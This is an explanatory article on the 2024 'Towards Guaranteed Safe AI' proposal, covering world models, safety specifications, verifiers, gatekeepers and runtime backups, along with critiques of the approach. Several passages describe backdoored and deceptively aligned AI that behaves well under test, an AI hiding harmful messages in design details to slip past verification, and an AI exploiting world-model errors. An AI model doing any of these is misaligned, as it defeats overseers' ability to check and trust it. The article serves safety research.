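# "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024): the proposal, its critics and the ARIA programme built on it

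## What the 2024 paper proposed, and why

Guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that it causes a specified harm. Three parts produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier proves, bounds or estimates how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Formal verification, the central tool of these approaches, is decades older than today's AI systems. The name "guaranteed safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that seventeen researchers published in May 2024.

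### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a fully described system has a stated property. Take a one-line program that accepts a whole number x and returns x² + x + 41, and suppose its users need the answer to be positive every time. A tester might try a million values of x and find no failures, but a proof covers every value. The sum x² + x equals x times (x + 1), which is the product of two neighbouring whole numbers. Neighbouring whole numbers never have opposite signs, so their product is never below zero and the answer is never below 41.

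Now suppose the users need the answer to be a prime number, one divisible only by 1 and itself. The program passes all forty tests from x = 0 to x = 39, but at x = 40 it returns 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Wing (2020) explains in *Trustworthy AI* that formal verification ends either in a proof that covers a whole domain of inputs or in a counterexample of this kind, which helps the engineer repair the program. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all use such methods. One of the best-known results is seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

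Even the proof that the answer is positive depends on a description of the machine, because it assumes that whole numbers can grow without limit. A standard 32-bit whole number cannot exceed about 2.1 billion, and on many computers a larger result wraps round into the negative numbers, so that x = 50,000 gives −1,794,917,255. Software engineers know their machines well enough to include such facts in the proof. The designer of a robot or a self-driving car knows its surroundings only in part, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identified this as perhaps the main difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) gave the verifier three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. GS AI applies the same arrangement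 to far more capable systems.

### Authors and origins

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" groups its authors as lead, core and contributing, and lists David "davidad" Dalrymple and Joar Skalse first. Dalrymple was then a programme director at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The other authors include the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and several specialists in formal methods.

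Co-authors Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann, who coordinated the work, described how it began in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Several of the senior authors met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and realised that their separate research plans were converging. A series of workshops followed to compare the plans. Ammann says the authors agree on the three-part architecture but disagree about how to build the parts.

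Some of the plans came from formal methods. Seshia aimed for AI that provably meets mathematical requirements, Wing asked how to extend proofs to machine-learned models and the data they encounter, and Christian Szegedy wanted AI to translate informal mathematics into a form that computers can check. Other plans came from fear of systems more capable than people. Russell proposed machines that remain uncertain about human preferences and have to learn them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted computer hardware to run only programs that carry a proof of their own compliance. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" between an AI system and the world, and Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, sought an AI that would avoid confidently wrong predictions of harm. Goldhaber also credited Eric Drexler, whose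 "open agency architecture" splits an AI system into separate modules that people can inspect.

### The argument against relying on tests

The argument starts from ordinary engineering, where a safety-critical structure has to meet a numerical limit on risk. Ammann repeated the paper's figure that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. She said a civil engineer today can put the chance that a particular bridge will collapse within ten years below one in a million, so long as the load stays under a stated weight. Her modern number illustrates the kind of statement engineers make and is not a measured rate. Engineers have rarely been able to make comparable statements about AI. They have applied formal verification to conventional safety-critical systems for decades, as the industrial standard IEC 61508 requires, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) found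 that applicable techniques for AI systems were lacking.

Testing could supply the number instead, but only when the acceptable failure rate is high enough to test in practice. Suppose a regulator wants a self-driving car to fail less than once in a million miles. The car must cover about three million miles without failure to establish that limit with 95% confidence, because a car that failed on average once per million miles would still have about a one in twenty chance of covering that distance without failing. A car maker can drive that far, but the trials needed to show that a system causes less than one catastrophe in a thousand years would take too long to run. In both cases, the arithmetic holds only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

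There are particular reasons to doubt that tests of powerful AI will match the conditions it meets in use. Ammann pointed out that a transformative system changes the world in which it operates, and so creates situations that no tester saw. People also search for failures on purpose. In evaluations, testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, but Dalrymple objected that users will prompt the model in ways the set does not include. Users can also build "scaffolding" around the model, meaning software that calls it repeatedly and feeds its answers back in, which multiplies the possibilities further. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, covers only what those people think of trying.

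The remaining worry is that a system may behave differently in tests than in deployment. Its makers may have trained it on data that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, and the tests may never include the trigger. Or the system may recognise the test and behave well until it is deployed, which researchers call deceptive alignment. More tests of the same kind give little protection, since a deceptive system would pass them too.

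Dalrymple put the alternative into symbols. An evaluation estimates the average rate of unsafe answers over a finite set of questions Q and passes the model if that rate is at most p. He would prefer a statement about an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions:

for every C in I, the probability of an unsafe course of events, given C, is at most p.

Deduction can establish a claim about every member of an infinite family, as it did for x² + x + 41, whereas no finite number of samples can. But deduction needs a mathematical description to start from, and the world model has to provide it.

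At this step, the argument comes to depend on the world model being right about conditions that nobody has observed. The problem of unfamiliar situations therefore remains, because the model may be wrong about them. Ammann replied, in her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that the assumptions at least become explicit, so critics can attack them one by one, while black-box testing rests on assumptions that nobody has written down. That is a real advantage, but it does not guarantee that the model is right.

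*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* claims less for the approach than two of its authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had claimed earlier, when they called provable safety "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The paper still argues that the main alternatives are inadequate, but it places GS AI in a portfolio with other safety work, and Goldhaber described evaluations as very valuable. In case the guarantee fails, the paper proposes that operators keep comparing the world with the model's predictions after deployment and switch to a more conservative backup system if the two diverge.

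### The definition

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier (Definition 3.1). A set of world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them, can replace a single one.

The definition sets no minimum strength for the guarantee. In his summary of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Skalse described a full formal proof as the most straightforward kind of guarantee. He also allowed a proof that bounds the probability of a violation and a proof that the system will converge on the specification as it receives more data or computing power. The paper grades all three parts on scales of rigour, so "guaranteed" covers assurances of very different strength.

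Appendix B states the proposal formally. The AI system is a policy π, a rule that determines what the system does based on what it has observed. The world model m takes the policy into account and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen. It returns a set because designers often cannot defend any single probability, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ takes values between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the requirement is fully met. The verifier V determines what can be guaranteed about ψ, given π and m. A guaranteed safe AI system is defined as the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, so safety is a property of all four components together, and the same policy with a different world model is a separate case.

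A water tank with an electric heater can serve as an example. The water must stay below 80 °C for an hour.

- **π:** the controller reads the temperature once a minute, switches the heater on if the reading is below 70 °C and otherwise switches it off.
- **m:** with the heater on, the water warms by at most 3 degrees a minute; with the heater off, it does not warm. The switch may also stick in the "on" position. The manufacturer knows only that the chance of this in any one minute lies somewhere between zero and one in a million. Each possibility within these limits contributes a distribution to the set.
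- **ψ:** an hour in which the water stays below 80 °C scores 1 and any other hour scores 0, so the average score under a distribution is the probability that the limit holds.

The verifier's proof assumes that the water starts below 73 °C. If the switch works, water below 70 °C at one reading warms by at most 3 degrees before the next, and water at 70 °C or above does not warm. Water below 73 °C at one reading is therefore still below 73 °C at the next, and so on through the hour. The water can exceed the limit only if the switch sticks, and the chance of that happening during any of the sixty minutes is at most 60 × 0.000001, or 0.00006. The average score is therefore at least 0.99994 under every distribution in the set, so the system passes if the operator has asked for 0.9999.

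The deduction doesn't require knowing the true chance of a stuck switch. But if someone installs the tank beside a furnace that warms the water even when the heater is off, the tank can overheat even though the deduction is still valid.

The example also illustrates a distinction Skalse stressed, between specifying a system's outputs and specifying their effects. Without a world model, a designer can specify only how outputs depend on inputs, such as "switch off at 70 °C". The requirement that matters is about the temperature of the water, and the designer needs a model of heating to connect the rule to that outcome.

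### The gatekeeper

The tank's controller is simple enough for anyone to read. Suppose the operator replaces it with a neural network that heats the water when electricity is cheap, and nobody can explain how the network decides. The operator can then place a small program between the network and the heater that lets an "on" command through only if the water is below 77 °C and otherwise keeps the heater off. Since a minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees, water that starts below 80 °C stays below it, apart from the same small risk of a stuck switch. The proof holds even if the network is clumsy, broken or malicious, because it assumes nothing about the network.

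The small program is a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system's output reach the world only if it passes verification. Ammann compared the idea with older proposals for "boxing" an AI, which tried to limit the channels through which the AI could act. A gatekeeper instead allows any action that the verifier has cleared. For this reason, Skalse could write that the strategy does not require researchers to solve interpretability, the problem of working out what happens inside a neural network.

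A power grid would need far longer proofs than the tank, and Dalrymple plans to have AI find them. The plan relies on proof certificates, which are records that a small, trusted program can check without repeating the search. For example, someone who doubts that 1,681 can be factored only has to multiply 41 by 41, however long it took another person to find those factors. Tegmark and Omohundro concluded that people can demand a safety proof from an AI system they do not understand or trust, because the check does not depend on the system's motives.

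In Dalrymple's workflow, adapted versions of the most capable AI models do three jobs. Some help experts write the world model and the specification, which people then audit. Others search for proofs. Another becomes the controller, after training that makes it easier to verify. The certificate can cover the whole controller before deployment. Alternatively, the verifier can check before each action that a backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. In the tank, the backup leaves the heater off.

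How opaque the AI can safely remain depends on what kind of output passes verification. In the discussion beneath Skalse's summary, a defender of the approach conceded that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then prove that the design met its specification. He expected that training the system to prefer simple designs, and penalising it for biased choices among equally simple ones, would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He hoped to fund an experiment. His critic replied that this could no longer be called a guarantee and amounted to "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe".

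The critic was right about designs that people will read. A penalty that probably discourages hidden messages is an ordinary safety measure and needs testing like any other. The objection is much weaker for the heater, whose controller sends one "on" or "off" a minute to a switch.

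## The world model: can reality be described well enough?

The water tank overheated because the model left out the furnace beside it, even though the proof contained no mistake. Any guarantee that depends on a world model can fail in the same way. Much of the dispute over GS AI is therefore about whether anyone can describe the relevant part of the world well enough.

A world model has to predict what will happen if the AI system produces a given output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for enough detail to express the safety specification, but does not require a complete description of the world. A model of the tank needs to include the temperature of the water, but not the movement of its molecules. The model also has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than could really happen.

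### Levels of world model

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

- **Level 0:** there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the system.
- **Level 1:** the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which describe what causes what and how likely each effect is. Researchers can test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed.
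- **Level 3:** human experts have fully audited the causal models, which machine learning may have helped to write.
- **Level 4:** someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** there is no world model, because the proof covers every possible world.

A designer could prove at Level 5 that the tank's controller, if it runs as written, never sends "on" when the reading is 70 °C or above. That proof would still hold beside the furnace, but the water could overheat anyway. One system can combine levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

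### Four ways to build one

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. They understand the assumptions best because they chose them. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places this method at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since a handwritten model that experts have checked fits Level 3 unless someone has also verified it against physics. The paper also includes the caveat that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand.

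Language models could do much of the writing instead. They would produce probabilistic programs, which make random choices, so running one many times gives a range of outcomes with their probabilities. A program for the tank might make the switch stick at random in a few runs. Experts can read and correct such code, and the level it reaches depends on how thoroughly they do so. The main difficulty is making the program's predictions accurate.

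Bengio proposes learning the model from data without becoming overconfident. Bayesian learning starts with many candidate theories T and, as data D arrive, raises the probability of those that predicted the data well. The probability of a theory given the data is written P(T | D). Suppose an engineer gives 90% to the theory that only the heater warms the water and 10% to the theory that the furnace warms it too. If the furnace is cold while she collects data, both theories predict the measurements equally well, so their probabilities do not change. Her forecast for a day when the furnace is lit still includes a 10% chance of extra heat. A method that kept only one theory might have ignored the furnace and made a confident, wrong forecast.

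Exact Bayesian learning usually takes too much computation. Bengio proposed training a large neural network to draw theories with approximately the right probabilities, and he expects the approximation to improve with more training. The paper puts the result at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the theories pass further checks. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the approach under the name Scientist AI. Scientist AI combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with a component that uses those theories to answer questions.

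The most ambitious method starts from physics. Physicists have no final theory, but their current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Modellers would then build upwards in verified steps, as scientists describe molecules in terms of atoms and fluids in terms of molecules. This would take an immense amount of computation.

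### Dickson's first three limitations

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) identifies two critiques as the most substantive she knew. One was a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library. The other was *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Andrew Dickson published in August 2024.

Dickson listed five limitations, the first three of which concern the world model. The first is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had used PropCheck, a formal verification tool, on part of the landing system. Dickson took this as a guarantee that the onboard software had no internal bugs, but pointed out that it did not cover the descent or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all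 Mars missions have failed, and he cited an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

The proof probably covered even less than Dickson thought. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* describes checks on the design of the terrain-navigation system, including how signals pass between parts of a circuit that reset separately. According to a speaker biography from the computer-graphics conference SIGGRAPH, a JPL engineer led verification of a programmable chip for the same landing system. Both suggest that PropCheck examined the logic of a chip and not the flight software. JPL's *Tricky Terrain Helping to Assure a Safe Rover Landing* bases confidence in the landing itself on careful design and extensive testing in the laboratory and the field.

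Supporters of GS AI accept that a proof is only about a model, since they define every guarantee relative to one. They and their critics disagree about how good the model can be, and Dickson's second and third limitations concern this question.

Dickson argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person, he wrote, would require simulating the virus and the whole human body over several years. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell, which Dickson put at two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The Illinois researchers have since simulated the same kind of cell through a full cycle of growth and division, which takes about 100 minutes, but simulating a whole human body is still far out of reach.

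Dickson's third limitation is that nobody can measure the initial conditions, the state of the world from which a prediction starts. He cited a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which scientists at Google completed in 2024. The map took up 1.4 petabytes and covered about a millionth of the brain, so a whole brain at the same rate would need 1.4 million petabytes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. It recommends inferring those facts from data and allowing for uncertainty, but does not work out how.

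### Accurate without being exact

The points about complexity and measurement are strongest if the model must predict exactly what will happen. Ammann replied that a safety proof doesn't need that much. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the prediction can be true without anyone knowing the exact temperature.

The proof requires a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system might do. Suppose the water in the tank is at 64.2 °C and a minute of heating brings it to 66.9 °C. The model records only that the water is below 65 °C and, because heating adds at most 3 degrees, allows any temperature below 68 °C a minute later, a range that includes the real result. Let f be one step of the real system, g one step of the model, and a the translation from real states into the model's terms. The model is sound if, for every real state,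 applying a and then g allows every result of applying f and then a. Any harm the real system could cause then also appears in the model, so a proof that the harm cannot occur in the model also rules it out in reality.

The same looseness reduces the need for measurement. The proof about the tank required the water to start below 73 °C, which one thermometer can establish. People's behaviour is much harder to predict, but the model can list their possible actions without assigning probabilities, and the verifier then has to check every one.

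But the looser the model, the less the gatekeeper can permit. It allows heating below 77 °C because a minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees. If the engineers could establish only that it adds at most 10 degrees, the gatekeeper would have to stop at 70 °C. With a limit of 60 degrees, the model would still be sound, but the gatekeeper would have to stop at 20 °C, and a tank at room temperature would never get warm.

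Traffic raises the same problem. If a model allows pedestrians to step out anywhere at any moment, the only provably safe car may be one that hardly moves. A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expected that any provable gate around an AI driver would either restrict the car too much to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

In a comment beneath Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. The tank is a counterexample, but a very simple one. Ammann's own example was a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, trained in a simulation that imitated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, which is evidence that a simplified model can be useful. But it isn't evidence that such a model can be sound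 because, as Ammann acknowledged, nobody had certified a limit on the simulation's errors.

Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and where small disturbances do not grow into large ones, such as the control of power grids. Like Dickson, she does not consider it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates choose such closed fields when they discuss feasibility, but appeal to the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that the work is important. This is a fair criticism of the broader claims, but it does not count against a guarantee offered only for a power grid.

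### Whether the model has left something out

A world model can allow for wide uncertainty in everything it includes and still omit something important, such as a furnace. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that a proof relative to a world model has not solved the problem but only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that time asking directly which threats worry them and why.

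*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies, as Ammann did in her interview, that the assumptions at least become explicit. It also argues that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would have to predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough models should be possible too. This second argument suggests that accurate prediction is possible, but it doesn't show that people could understand the model, which an auditor needs. The predictions might come from a network that nobody can read, which would put the model at Level 1.

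Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, objected more generally in a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A self-driving car can estimate the ordinary variation in conditions like those in its training data. It must also recognise when it has met something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of scooter, and Dietterich believes no one can guarantee that it will. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes getting machine-learning systems to "know what they don't know" as an open research problem.

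The post shows how easily an assumption can be overlooked. Its author first wrote that if all cars followed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A commenter pointed out that a road might be slippery or that a car might misread the road's layout. The author then revised the claim to say that cars following the rules would only *cause* accidents when their sensors were wrong. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions, and the author renamed the post accordingly.

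Dietterich's standard would also rule out an unconditional proof about a bridge, so he objects to the claim of proof, not to the use of mathematics in engineering. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he treats safety as continual redesign, in which engineers look for anomalies and near misses and adapt the system to them.

### How wrong can the model be?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula that accounts for errors in the model. If a specification is proved for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

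For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The true probability may be higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm, but the proof supports only 37%. With ε = 0.000001, the figure rises to about 99.9%. The guarantee's strength therefore depends heavily on ε, and the paper gives no method for finding ε.

Engineers could try to measure how often the model is wrong. The tank's operator asked for a probability of at least 0.9999, which allows a 0.0001 chance of failure. The stuck switch may account for 0.00006 of that, leaving 0.00004 for errors in the model. Spread over sixty minutes, this allows at most one wrong minute in 1.5 million. To establish that limit with 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 4.5 million minutes of observation without an error, by the same arithmetic as for the self-driving car. This would take eight and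 a half years with one tank, or about a month with a hundred. If all the tanks were in cool rooms, the observations still wouldn't show the effect of a furnace, however many tanks there were.

The world model thus reintroduces the testing problem it was meant to avoid. But engineers can reuse a well-tested model of heating for every new controller, whereas tests of one neural network may reveal little about the next. Monitoring can also catch some errors before they do harm.

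A capable AI system could make ε harder to estimate. In ordinary use, an error in the model might matter once in a million steps. But a system that searches for actions the verifier will accept may find that error and exploit it repeatedly. The estimate has to hold for the actions the AI will choose, which may be very different from the ones engineers observed.

### The test case of DNA synthesis

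DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and someone could use them to make a dangerous pathogen. Both sides of the debate have used the machines as an example, but they often discuss different guarantees.

Example 4.7 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the most demanding. An AI system would use a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify, for each requested sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Dickson's objection applies fully here, because the risk depends on the human body and on what people do with the product. Hatfield-Dodds had a similar proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro in mind when he said that proving DNA safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

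Ammann proposed a narrower check of whether a virus could enter a human cell. A virus must enter a cell to infect it, so the check would not require simulating the rest of the body. It would reject any sequence that might allow entry. She acknowledged that this would exclude some helpful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation.

Her proposal answers Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. Modelling biology is still difficult, because the check must never miss a way into the cell, and no one has yet shown that such a model is sound. Dickson also noted that DNA can cause harm without a virus, and this check would not cover such harm.

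In a comment beneath Ammann's post, Omohundro described a third guarantee, in which a biosafety board would list approved sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. The proof would contain no biology, so Dickson's arguments about simulating cells and measuring bodies do not affect it. His point about symbols and the world still applies, since the real machine has to match its description and resist tampering. Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe, although their 2023 paper had called for designs that were "provably safe for humans".

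*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* elsewhere mentions machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences would be as easy to check as a list of approved ones, but it would let through any dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to forbid. The approved list blocks unknown sequences, including harmless ones, until the board has reviewed them. The board still has to judge which sequences are dangerous, and if it approves one of those by mistake, the machine will make it without violating the proof.

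## The specification and the verifier: what would be proved, and about what?

A biosafety board that approves a dangerous sequence has made a mistake in the safety specification, and no proof can correct it. The verifier checks only whether the system meets the requirement that people wrote down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications on a scale like the one for world models:

- **Level 0:** there is no specification.
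- **Level 1:** a pool of human judges evaluates the system by intuition and preference.
- **Level 2:** people write the requirement in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
- **Level 3:** people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express, such as the water tank's temperature limit.
- **Level 4:** the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks that nobody can interpret determine what some of its terms refer to.
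- **Level 5:** AI writes the specification in parts, and people audit every part.
- **Level 6:** people write formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties by hand, with substantial effort.
- **Level 7:** the specification encodes everything people might want, in every context.

Engineers already write Level 3 specifications for drones, robots and medical devices. The work is much harder for systems that act in open settings. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, designers would need a formal definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to trace what people do with the advice. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

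### A definition of harm

Appendix A of the paper offers a definition of harm. It comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*; Halpern is also an author of the GS AI paper. The definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, so that one can change a variable and work out what follows. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. The model also contains a default utility, roughly what the person could normally expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

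- the utility of the actual outcome is below the default;
- choosing this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead of it on a highway. It will hit the car within eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need ten to take over. The system steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less severely than a collision would have. Let no injury score 1, the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, with a default of 1.

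The first condition holds, since 0.5 is below 1. The second depends on what "caused" means. Appendix A uses a simplified test, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, Bob would have scored 0, so by this test the swerve did not harm him. The full definition allows some actual facts to be held fixed in the comparison, such as the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. If that fact is held fixed and the swerve is removed, Bob is unhurt, so by this definition the swerve did harm him.

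This comparison seems strange, but the simple test has a serious fault. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the simple test implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

A specification that forbade all harm would leave the car with no permitted action, because doing nothing also harms Bob by the full definition. Beckers and colleagues therefore define "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. A rule against strict harm permits swerving into the fence and forbids hitting the stationary car. But Bob claims that he could have steered round the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the same swerve counts as strict harm.

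The default matters just as much. A waiter who receives no tip is harmed where tips are a normal part of his income, as in the United States, but not where nobody expects them. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree. That is useful in a dispute after an accident, but a verifier needs the defaults and the options beforehand, so someone has to choose them for every situation the specification covers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that collective deliberation should ideally set the risk criteria, and it calls the definition of harm "just a starting point".

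### What is written and what is meant

Even a simple specification can differ from what its author meant. Suppose the tank's operator wants all the water to stay below 80 °C, but the specification covers only the temperature at the thermometer, which sits below the heater. During the day a pump circulates the water, so the thermometer reading is roughly right for the whole tank. At night the pump is off and heat collects at the top, where the water can exceed 80 °C even though the specification is met.

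Now suppose the operator trains a neural network to store as much cheap heat as possible. Electricity is cheapest at night, so training favours heating then, and the water at the top can pass 80 °C while the thermometer still reads 75 °C. A controller without this goal might occasionally overheat the top by accident, but optimisation makes overheating routine. It selects the permitted plan that scores best, and a plan often scores well because it avoids a restriction that the intended requirement would have imposed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

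The paper concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning. It also requires every specification to have a maximum score, so that a system that satisfies it completely gains nothing by going further. This removes the specification's own incentive to go further, but the network would still be rewarded for cheap heat. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit several different sets of preferences equally well.

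*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers three modest replies. Designers can list the states a system must avoid, which is easier than describing everything people value. They can use AI to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. Outsiders can also inspect the specification because it is explicit; a plumber, for example, might ask where the thermometer is.

### Recoverable instead of safe

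Ammann's main reply is to use a backup controller, as in Dalrymple's workflow. The verifier then has to show only that the backup could still restore safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

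Ammann relies on a version that Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) described in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment). It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes further commands that should keep the system safe afterwards.
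3. A decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence passes, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest.
4. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The module starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one. The system therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as the model is right and the module checks correctly.

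Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another, using unverified neural networks for collision avoidance. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500, and fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. This is good evidence that the architecture can control untrusted components, but not that the aircraft model matches real aircraft.

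The method also addresses part of Dickson's complaint that any guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann replied that short periods are enough if the verifier keeps repeating the check. But the backup needs a plan that stays safe indefinitely. The F-16s' initial plan was to fly in clockwise circles forever, which works only because the model leaves out fuel. In practice, circling would give people time to intervene. A car can pull over and stop, but a power grid has no equally harmless state, so its backup would have to be able to run the grid.

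Requiring commands to be "recoverable" still leaves a gap between what the specification says and what people meant by it. Mehmood and colleagues define a recoverable command as one after which the system can remain in admissible states, but people still have to say which states those are. If the tank's admissible states are defined by the thermometer reading, the backup will keep the reading within limits even if the tank's actual temperature is outside them.

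### Would a real guarantee need a monitor?

Ammann also relies on monitoring for departures from the world model. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a GS AI guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor checks whether the model still holds. Mitsch and Platzer's (2016) *ModelPlex* method derives such monitors from the safety proof and proves them correct. As long as the monitor finds that the system fits the model, the proof applies to the actual run.

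For the tank beside the furnace, the monitor would detect that the water was warming with the heater off. It would then switch to the backup, which only turns the heater off, so the furnace would keep warming the water. Mitsch and Platzer therefore promise safety only if there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. The tank would also need a backup that can handle such a departure, perhaps by letting in cold water.

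Hatfield-Dodds's retort still partly applies to how advocates present their numbers. The figure of 0.00006 for the tank leaves out the chance that the model is wrong and the monitor and backup also fail to prevent the harm.

### How strong is the guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers on a longer scale.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Produces no quantitative guarantee |
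| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised at Level 1, standardised at Level 2, with randomly varied details at Level 3 |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures; at Level 5 it also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every possible input; at Level 7 it tries the most worrying areas first |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
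| 9 | Establishes a limit that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, relative to the world model |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A formal proof that failure is impossible in the model needs only Level 9, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

Two claims about the tank illustrate the main differences. "The controller never sends 'on' when the reading is 70 °C or above" is a yes-or-no claim that a proof can settle. "The chance of overheating in an hour is at most 0.00006" is a sound bound, meaning that the true chance may be lower but, if the model is right, cannot be higher.

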